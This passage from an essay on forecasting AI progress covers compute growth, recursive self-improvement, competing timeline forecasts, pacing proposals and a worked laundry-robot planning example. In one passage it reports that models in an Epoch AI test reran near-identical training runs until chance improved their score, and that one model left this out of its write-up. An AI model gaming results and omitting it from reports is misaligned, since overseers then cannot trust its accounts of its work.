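If training computation keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year for five more years, it will increase by 5 × 0.556, or about 2.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 600). If spending then levels off and falling hardware prices are the only source of growth, at an illustrative factor of 1.4 a year, the next ten years would add 10 × 0.146, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 29), compared with 5.6 orders of magnitude at the old rate.

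The table shows how long a developer would wait to remove a weakness by brute force, depending on how much more computation it needs.

| Computation needed, compared with today | Wait if growth continues | Wait if growth slows after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 7.2 years | 13 years |
| 100,000 times | 9 years | 20 years |

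In this example, more computation removes many weaknesses by the early 2030s but few for a long time afterwards. Unless somebody makes a discovery, a weakness that survives until 2032 is likely to last much longer than the record of the 2020s would suggest. A forecaster who extends the rate of removal from 2020 to 2026 up to 2045 would therefore expect weaknesses to disappear too quickly, which is the opposite error to the known-weakness assumption.

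Better algorithms could make up the difference. If they kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of 3.0 a year, they would add 4.8 orders of magnitude over the slow decade, three times as much as the hardware. But that rate may not continue, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the measured gains depended on training runs getting larger.

### How AI research could speed itself up

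More researchers could also make up the difference, and AI systems may be able to do the research. Better AI would then find better methods faster, and those methods would improve the AI further, in a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. I. J. Good expected it to begin around 1978.

Once AI does AI research, each doubling of its efficiency lets the same computers do more research per month. But each doubling also usually takes more research than the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates if the research done per month grows faster than the research needed for each doubling.

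Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month, and that the first doubling takes a year. Progress then accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows if each needs more than twice as much. If each needs 1.5 times as much, for example, the second doubling takes 1.5/2 of a year, or nine months, and the third takes under seven months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

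Chips are an encouraging precedent for people who expect AI progress to accelerate, though writers usually cite them as evidence against it. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) notes that keeping up Moore's law now takes over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors on a chip has doubled more than twenty times since then, so each doubling needed only about 16% more research than the one before, far below the dividing line. AI algorithms could be very different, and chip researchers also had growing equipment budgets.

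The loop might fade mainly for lack of equipment. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company cannot double its computers by improving its software. If doubling the AI workforce raises useful research by only 30%, because the extra workers have to wait for experiments, then with the same factor of 1.5 each doubling takes 1.5/1.3 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer. The loop would then fade even in the favourable case.

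### Tests of AI as a researcher

OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the figures, and EconoTimes summarizes them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
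| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the rise in the success rate does not measure ability alone, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

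The figures also overstate how much agents speed up research. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work and took none of the researcher's time, the work would take 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. Checking the agents' work reduces that speed-up. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, than lose the agents. This suggests that the agents are very useful and that these researchers value a given percentage of computing power more than the same percentage of colleagues.

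METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomized trial in which each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial used only one task, and an agent could check its own score on it.

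Epoch AI tested whether models can do a harder part of AI research, inventing a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after allowing for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

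Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol did not mention this in its write-up. A company using such agents would have to check everything they reported. Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still did not match it, so they lacked skill in carrying out ideas as well as in having them.

This was a test against one paper, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Research can also speed up without AI that invents methods alone, since people can supply the ideas while agents do the engineering. But the loop would then still depend on people, whose number doesn't double every few months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

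### Twenty years or one

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median date of around 2045 for AI automating all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. The two forecasts differ on several premises, some of which we can already check.

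Erdil argues that no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so he uses revenue instead. He estimates that the world's wages for remote work total roughly $20 trillion a year. If sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects their growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Those companies' combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

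Erdil's central forecast has the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling. If seven doublings are needed and the first takes a year, all seven take 26 years with this slowdown and seven years without it. If the growth rate fell by only 10% per doubling, they would take about ten years, so Erdil is wrong that any slowdown would still lead to a forecast of several decades. AI companies' revenue growth has not slowed yet. Their revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026.

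Lifland and colleagues instead extend measures of how useful AI is inside AI companies. They forecast when a company would rather have AIs alone do its research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| What they extended | When AI could replace the best researchers |
|---|---|
| The recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
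| The share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, assuming AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because every row extrapolates from a short, recent record of fast progress.

**Whether AI is already accelerating research.** METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues call METR's estimate their biggest reason for changing their forecast. Even the most aggressive version of their August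 model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November.

Their forecasts had already changed in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Three months later, all the forecasters expected AI to replace the best researchers in 2027. Forecasters are right to respond to new evidence, but a forecast that can move this far because of one uncertain measurement may well move back.

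Erdil thinks research is no easier to automate than other work, because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results. Epoch AI's October test supports him on inventing methods, but OpenAI's figures show that agents now do much of the surrounding work. He also expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's AI computing power no more than doubled. A 1.7-fold speed-up is far below that threshold, so it doesn't contradict his forecast.

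Erdil expects AI workers to need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace, which he puts at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain. Matching all eight billion human brains would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10²¹ in late 2024, about 2,000 times less, and closing that gap would take many years even with enormous spending.

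This is a good reason to think AI will not replace the world's office workers by 2028. It matters much less for AI research, because by the same estimate, AI doing the work of a thousand researchers would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, one four-thousandth of what those chips could do. Much of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from the difference between what AI can do and what companies have widely deployed. AI could reach expert level at all office work in 2030 and still not do most of it until the 2040s.

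### Vinge's claim that forecasting stops

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA conference that within thirty years people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that the new intelligence would then drive progress itself, partly by creating still greater intelligence, and that existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He compared the change to the rise of humans, whose actions other animals could not have foreseen.

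Yudkowsky, a critic of Bio Anchors, accepted part of this. Someone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves would play chess as well as Deep Blue, but even a weak player could predict that Deep Blue would beat him. Similarly, we might predict what a more intelligent system would achieve without predicting how, as long as we knew what it was trying to do. That condition is hard to meet, because developers cannot yet be sure what their systems will aim for.

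Mathematical limits, such as Shannon's result on encrypted messages, hold for any intelligence. Vinge's argument that we cannot predict what follows the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence is strongest on detailed questions about jobs or politics. It does not support the assumption that today's weaknesses will last, since a greater intelligence would be better than we are at removing them.

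### Funding cuts and financial crashes

Progress can also slow because people stop paying for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the exponential growth in the possibilities that programs had to consider. The council then limited its support to a few universities, and large-scale public funding returned only with the Alvey programme in 1983. American military funding for AI also shrank in the 1970s, and another downturn followed in the late 1980s, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Historians call these periods *AI winters*.

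AI research slowed during the AI winters, but computers kept improving because businesses bought faster machines for other purposes. Chess programs grew stronger throughout as the machines improved, and researchers popularized backpropagation in 1986. A new winter might do more damage, because AI companies are now among the main buyers of the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would lose much of the money that pays for developing better ones.

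After the dotcom crash of 2000, the fibre-optic cables that telecom companies had laid too early stayed useful for decades. AI chips become outdated within about five years, so a crash today would leave less useful equipment behind. Even so, the internet kept growing after its crash, and a 1999 forecast of what people would do online in 2015 would have suffered more from a lack of imagination than from the crash.

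### Losing the supply of chips

One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could interrupt that supply for years.

Suppose training computation stopped growing for three years while algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3.0 a year. Effective compute would grow by 1.4 orders of magnitude in that time instead of 3.1. Developers would need about 1.6 years at the old pace to make up the difference, so the interruption would delay progress by a little over half its length. The delay could be shorter at first, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training, or longer, if researchers need growing computing power to find better algorithms.

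### Law and deliberate delay

Scientists have sometimes delayed their own work. In July 1974 a group of biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers resumed most of them under safety rules after a meeting at Asilomar the following February.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI progress had been so fast since roughly the summer of 2026 that companies must slow it down. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for a voluntary slowdown, along with mandatory safety rules.

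On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his other proposals for the law, including outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

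These steps are small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the announcement a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and using existing models during the six-week delay, so it may set progress back by much less than six weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new frontier model, but it stays short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are rough, since earlier versions of the model did not predict the acceleration of 2026. But the true delay from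 a 60-day wait would have to be about three times as long to reach even one year, and Amodei hoped that pacing might add one or two.

Häggström (2026) called the 14 days wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Forecasters looking to 2040 can ignore a delay of 37 or 126 days, but an international agreement that held for ten years could leave many of today's weaknesses in place.

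## How to forecast when weaknesses may be removed

Suppose in December 2026 a company that runs care homes is planning a laundry for its residents' own clothes. The laundry will open at the end of 2029, need new equipment at the end of 2036 and close at the end of 2046. The planners expect people to do the folding throughout, because robots do it badly. They can check this expectation by defining the weakness exactly, estimating the chance that brute force or a discovery removes it by each of those dates, and allowing for disruptions. Most of the inputs are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works.

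### Defining the failure

"Robots are clumsy" is a poor premise because people could argue about when it stopped being true. A testable version is "No robot, working without help, can fold clothes it has never handled before with at most one failure in a hundred attempts." Google's newest robot model failed to fold trousers in 60% of attempts, so its failure rate would have to fall about sixtyfold to meet that standard. The true gap is probably wider, because a robot would also have to fold other clothes, such as cardigans and socks.

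The pass mark should depend on what the plan requires. If a robot fails on one garment in ten, someone has to stand beside it all day and the laundry saves little. At one failure in a hundred, one person could look after several robots.

The forecaster then checks whether the weakness follows from a mathematical or physical limit. People fold clothes with two hands, their eyesight and a brain, so no such limit prevents a machine from doing it. The same reasoning applies to anything people can already do. For something nobody can do, such as predicting which resident will fall ill next March, the forecaster would have to ask whether the necessary information exists.

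### The chance that brute force is enough

Robots increasingly practise in simulation, where more practice mainly requires more computation. Nobody has published how much more computation a sixtyfold improvement in folding would take. If each tenfold increase halved the failures, it would take about 800,000 times today's computation. Suppose the forecaster thinks the answer lies between 100 and a billion times today's computation, and treats each of the seven tenfold steps in that range as equally likely to contain it.

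Suppose also that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year for five years, and that budgets then stop rising and growth slows to 1.4-fold a year. Training computation would be about 47 times today's level at the end of 2029, 3,300 times at the end of 2036 and 94,000 times at the end of 2046. By the end of 2036 it would have covered about one and a half of the seven steps, which gives a 22% chance that brute force has removed the weakness. The chance rises to 42% by the end of 2046. For 2029 the chance is zero because the range starts at exactly 100, and that estimate is too confident.

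### The chance of a discovery

A forecaster can guess how often useful discoveries arrive without knowing what they will be. AI's three major discoveries since 2012 amount to about one every five years. If two in five such discoveries would help robots handle cloth, a useful one arrives about once every twelve years.

The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is 1/12. The chance that a single day passes without the discovery is about 1 − λ/365. Multiplying that together for every day in T years gives almost exactly e^(−λT), so the chance that the discovery arrives within T years is:

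1 − e^(−λT)

For three years, λT is 3/12, or 0.25, so the chance is 22%. The table also shows the chance if the average wait is half or twice as long.

| Average wait for a discovery | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| 12 years | 22% | 57% | 81% |
| 24 years | 12% | 34% | 57% |

If the average wait for a discovery that would remove a weakness is twelve years, the chance that no such discovery comes is 78% until 2029 but only 19% until 2046. Assuming that the weakness will persist is therefore reasonable in a short forecast but not in a long one.

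These figures count a discovery as complete when a robot can pass the test. Engineering delays lower short forecasts much more than long ones. If engineers need another two years to turn the idea into a working machine, the chance by 2029 falls from 22% to 8%, but the chance by 2046 falls only from 81% to 78%.

### Combining the two routes

The weakness remains only if both routes fail. Brute force has a 78% chance of failing to remove it by 2036, and discovery has a 43% chance of failing. If the two are independent, the chance that the weakness remains in 2036 is 0.78 × 0.43, or about 34%.

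| What removes the weakness | By end of 2029 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force alone | 0% | 22% | 42% |
| Discovery alone | 22% | 57% | 81% |
| Either | 22% | 66% | 89% |

The routes are not independent, since they could both fail if, for example, nobody makes a cheap sensor that can feel cloth. But the chance that at least one works can't be lower than the chance that the likelier one does, so it is at least 57% for 2036.

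### Adding disruptions

The forecaster can now vary the rates. In a faster case, AI takes over much of the research and doubles the rate of discovery after 2029. In a slower case, a war, a crash or an international agreement halves the rate of discovery after 2029 and limits growth in computation to 1.4-fold a year.

| Case | Weight | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 60% | 66% | 89% |
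| Faster | 20% | 81% | 97% |
| Slower | 20% | 48% | 73% |
| Weighted average | | 65% | 88% |

Including disruptions that could speed up or slow down progress barely changes the average forecast, but it shows how far off that average could be. It also changes the likely explanation if the weakness survives, because the slower case has a weight of only 20% but accounts for 43% of the chance that people are still needed to fold clothes in 2046.

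The weights are the least reliable inputs. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) compared the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 with what happened. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his political and cultural forecasts failed, including a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. In *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that no trend line can predict them.

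### Davidson's rule for events that have never happened

The rate of one discovery in twelve years came from a short list of past discoveries and a guess about how many would help. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a more systematic way to set a rate when there is no trend to extend. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into it and that nobody has yet built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

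He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for an event with an unknown but constant chance. If every value of that chance is assumed equally likely at first, then after N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(N + 2). This is equivalent to starting the count with one success and one failure. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of failing again is 65/66 in the next year and 66/67 in the year after. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is the product of sixteen such fractions, which is 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

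But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. In his central case, Davidson replaces the 50% with 1/300, which he chose by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took and at inventions that transformed work. Each year of failure adds one to the denominator, so after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of success within the next sixteen years is about 4%.

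The estimated chance of AGI also depends on what counts as a try. If Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total work done by researchers, the chance by 2036 is 8%. If he counts increases in the computation used for the largest systems, it is 15%, because he expected computation to grow quickly, which would mean many tries within a few years. After combining these versions and giving some initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, he got 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

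Davidson concludes that decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. Someone could put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they had believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The rule has two main faults. First, its result depends mostly on the chance of success on the first try, and people can choose very different values for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), doubted that a "first trial" means anything in this setting and called the method useless. Second, the rule deliberately leaves out how close researchers seem to be to success. The explainer lists among the acknowledged weaknesses that the near-term chances were too high, because the AI of the day was nowhere near AGI. Now that AI has proved famous conjectures, most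 forecasters would adjust Davidson's 8% upwards. His figure works best as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology.

The rule is a good check on the laundry estimate when used that way. In 2010, researchers at Berkeley reported a robot that took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. Suppose a forecaster at the time had given robots a one in ten chance of passing the laundry test in the following year. After sixteen years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/26, which implies a 29% chance of passing by 2036 and 44% by 2046. If each coming year counts as three past ones, because so many more people and computers are working on the problem, these chances rise to 55% and 71%.

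All of these are below the 65% and 88% in the main estimate, so the forecaster should either lower the estimate or name the evidence that justifies it. One piece of evidence is that Google's previous model never folded the trousers, while the new one succeeded in 40% of attempts. Davidson's rule misses this improvement because it counts both results as failures.

### Erdil's calculation from the brain and evolution

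Erdil starts from the human brain to estimate when AI will match people, as other forecasters had before him. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, combined this with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI experts in 2012 how far their fields had come in twenty years. Extending that pace, he estimated that human-level AI would take a century or longer.

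Erdil reasons that a brain proves certain resources are enough for any mental task that people can do:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second while doing the task
- about 10²⁴ operations of training, which is that rate over the billion seconds a person lives by the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in while learning
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, since it has to fit in the human genome, which evolution found using far less than 10⁴⁵ operations

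For most tasks, developers already have everything on this list except the algorithm, so Erdil estimates how much computation they must use before finding one. He treated the fifteen tenfold steps between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ operations as equally likely and counted three of them, which gave a 20% chance by 2030. Starting from 10²⁶, the low end of his range for past use, there are nineteen steps, and the chance is 3/19, or 16%. After halving the 20%, he argued that the true chance should be significantly above 10% because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

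The upper end of the range is hard to defend. Evolution was not a directed search for a learning algorithm, and researchers who understand their experiments may need far fewer of them. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the chance by 2030 would be 3/6, or 50%. But evolution may have produced intelligence with unusually little computation. People can only live on a planet where it produced intelligence, so its success here doesn't show how much computation such a search usually takes. The true figure could be above 10⁴⁵.

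The method also depends on computation continuing to grow. If total use grew only 1.4-fold a year after 2030, developers would cover just over two more steps by the end of 2046, and the chance by then would be about 36%.

Erdil and Davidson disagree about how a failed attempt should change the forecast. Under Davidson's rule, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Erdil's calculation assumes the search must succeed by 10⁴⁵ operations, so each failed step raises the chance for the next one, from one in fifteen today to one in twelve after three more failures. This makes sense only if such a limit exists.

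The human brain shows that a modest amount of computation can control a pair of hands, but this is only partial proof that robots can do laundry. Robots also need the hands themselves, and developers have far fewer recordings of touch than of text. Erdil also expects AI to match people early at scientific reasoning and late at seeing and moving, because evolution has given people very efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning. The results of 2026 fit this so far, since AI was solving long-standing problems in mathematics before it could reliably fold trousers.

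### When a plan needs several weaknesses removed

To run the laundry without staff, a robot would have to fold clothes, pull single garments out of a tangled heap, read worn name labels, notice stains and recover when it drops something. Suppose robots' weakness at each of these five tasks has an 80% chance of disappearing by 2046. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that all five disappear is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a single advance would remove all of them, the chance is 80%.

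The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an advance that removes all five weaknesses. Without it, each weakness independently has a 60% chance of disappearing, which keeps the overall chance for each at 80%. The chance that all five disappear is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or about 54%.

Someone who distrusts the known-weakness assumption can easily make the opposite mistake and assume that every weakness will disappear on time. On the main estimate, if the company opened its laundry in 2029 with no folding tables or staff, there would be a 78% chance that no robot could do even the folding. Driverless-car companies made a similar mistake when they announced cars without steering wheels for 2021.

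Davidson tried a version of his model in which researchers must reach several goals before they have AGI. This mainly lowered the chance of AGI in the early decades. It hardly changed the chance by 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached. A forecaster who knows which parts of a job AI can already do should multiply only the chances that it will master the remaining parts.

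It also helps to ask whether the plan needs every item. If the company sewed a machine-readable tag into each garment, the robot would no longer have to read worn labels. With four weaknesses left, the estimate that assumes independence rises from 33% to 41%.

### One date or a wide range

The main estimate gives robots an even chance of passing the folding test by about mid-2033. If the forecaster reports only that date, the company will probably plan for a date between 2032 and 2035. But the same estimate gives a 10% chance that robots pass by early 2028 and a 10% chance that people are still needed after 2048.

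In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts of transformative AI should cover a wide range of dates. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range, and that most of them have wide ranges themselves. For example, Kokotajlo, who is associated with very early dates, at the time considered 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. But he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% chance of arriving after about 2050.

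By November, Kokotajlo's group had moved most of its forecasts to 2027. Anyone who had prepared for the whole range, rather than only for his earlier median of 2030, would already have had a plan for 2027.

Ord warns that ministers may misuse uncertainty by picking whichever date suits them because experts cannot rule it out, or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until it is too late to do much. He also defends slow projects. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

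The argument from disagreement is weaker when some forecasters have better records than others, as they now do for short-range questions about AI. A range of three to a hundred years is also of little use to a planner. Forecasters can often justify a narrower range for a single weakness that people test every few months. But the typical error still grows the further ahead they forecast, and one of the faults in Bio Anchors was that it used single values instead of ranges.

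### Finding the assumptions in a plan

The laundry's planners might never have noticed that they were making a forecast about robots. RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends to a single most likely future, which made sense during the Cold War but not after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

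1. List the assumptions that would change the plan significantly if they were false.
2. Find the ones that some plausible event could break before the planning horizon.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if that would be better.
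5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls assumptions that pass the first test "load-bearing". In 1987 his team found one in a draft of Army doctrine, the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in advanced long-range weapons. The Army rewrote the doctrine to say how important it was to keep that lead. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturing company that its plans relied on the boom continuing, and the market fell while the company was still considering this.

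For the laundry, the load-bearing assumption is that people will do the folding until 2046. One signpost could be an independent tester reporting that a robot fails less than one time in ten when folding unfamiliar clothes. Another might be that a robot trained in simulation does equally well with real cloth. A shaping action would be to buy residents clothes that robots can fold easily. A hedging action would be to leave floor space and power for robots and to rent the folding tables rather than buy them.

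Dewar and colleagues also explain when to start hedging. The planner takes the earliest date at which the assumption could plausibly fail and subtracts the time the hedge needs. If an assumption is safe for 25 years and the hedge takes eight, the planner can wait 17 years. There is a one in ten chance that the laundry's assumption will fail by early 2028, and refitting the building would take perhaps two years, so the company should include the hedge in the original design.

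A signpost has to be unambiguous, which is difficult. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A tester could check whether AI had completed the projects, but the share of research is harder to check because figures such as OpenAI's depend on which tasks its researchers choose to hand over to AI.

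RAND's method doesn't supply probabilities, and planners will miss some assumptions. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove in the short term that the method works. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a much weaker test than scoring forecasts.

### Watching for what nobody listed

Signposts only help with changes that somebody has thought of. Two US defence offices asked the National Research Council how to forecast disruptive technologies ten to twenty years ahead. The resulting report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), argues that the value of such forecasts lies in reducing surprise, and that relying only on historical data makes people expect gradual change.

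A National Research Council committee doubted that expert consensus would help, pointing out that a technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it to mature when it did. The committee wanted forecasters to consult younger researchers and people outside the United States, and to consider "wild cards", meaning ideas that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they worked. Because long-range forecasts go out of date quickly, it recommended a permanent system that continually takes in new evidence. Decision-makers would use it to follow several possible futures instead of one best guess.

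The committee made the known-weakness assumption itself while describing this system. It advised the builders to use computers for gathering data and calculating, and to leave pattern recognition and interpreting language to people, who did them best. That was right about the computers of 2010, and the committee presented it as a point about current technology. But the committee also expected the system to take years to build, and within two years deep networks had transformed image recognition, so the advice needed its own signpost.

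The UK Ministry of Defence's more recent forecast, *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), compares five different future worlds to find features they share. It calls a feature a "good bet" if it appears in all five and a "probable bet" if it appears in many. For a third group, unlikely developments with very large effects, it advises either making a contingency plan or deliberately accepting the risk.

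The analysts mostly avoid treating AI's present weaknesses as permanent. They consider it feasible that AI will progress from general intelligence to superintelligence by 2040, and they describe people moving from approving each decision to only starting the process, or having no part in it. They do expect enemies to remain able to corrupt an AI system's data or manipulate the system. This is reasonable because attackers keep adapting and defences against them have a poor record. But the analysts don't explain why they expect this weakness to last, or what would show that it was ending.

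The Ministry also puts superintelligence in the unlikely group without giving a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" means 2% or 20%. If the same people wrote similar assumptions about AI into all five worlds, finding a feature in every one of them adds little evidence that it will occur.

### Planning without dates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should depend much less on such forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and that governments should deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

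Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which summarises their case, explains that insurers can price fire insurance because many houses have burned down, but there are no such records for AI disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour collecting evidence, protecting democratic institutions, building technical defences and taking steps that would help however AI develops. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that policymakers will have to react quickly to unforeseen effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

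Their objection is strongest for events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, and weaker for robots folding clothes, which people test regularly. "Over decades" is also a forecast about dates, and some of their recommendations depend on AI staying under human control. If the effects came within five years, governments might not have time to build the recommended resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments are reluctant to invest in resilience even now.

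Resilience also costs money. Suppose that leaving room for robots adds $300,000 to the cost of the laundry, while rebuilding it for them in 2036 would cost $1 million. Ignoring interest, the extra room is worth paying for if the chance that the company will want robots by then is above 30%. If it would want them as soon as they passed the folding test, the chance is 65% in the main estimate, 48% in the slower case and 81% in the faster one, all well above 30%. Only the least favourable form of Davidson's rule, which gives 29%, would change the decision. The company can therefore decide without an accurate date, as long as it knows whether the chance is above 30%.

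### When a weakness outlasts the forecast

Forecasters should also decide in advance what they will conclude if nothing happens. Suppose someone thinks the average wait for a discovery is equally likely to be 6 years or 24. The chance of a discovery within ten years is then 58%. If ten years pass without one, the probability that the average wait is 24 years rises from 50% to 78%, and the chance of a discovery in the following ten years falls to 45%. Raising the estimate because the discovery seems overdue would be a mistake, unless there was other evidence that it was close.

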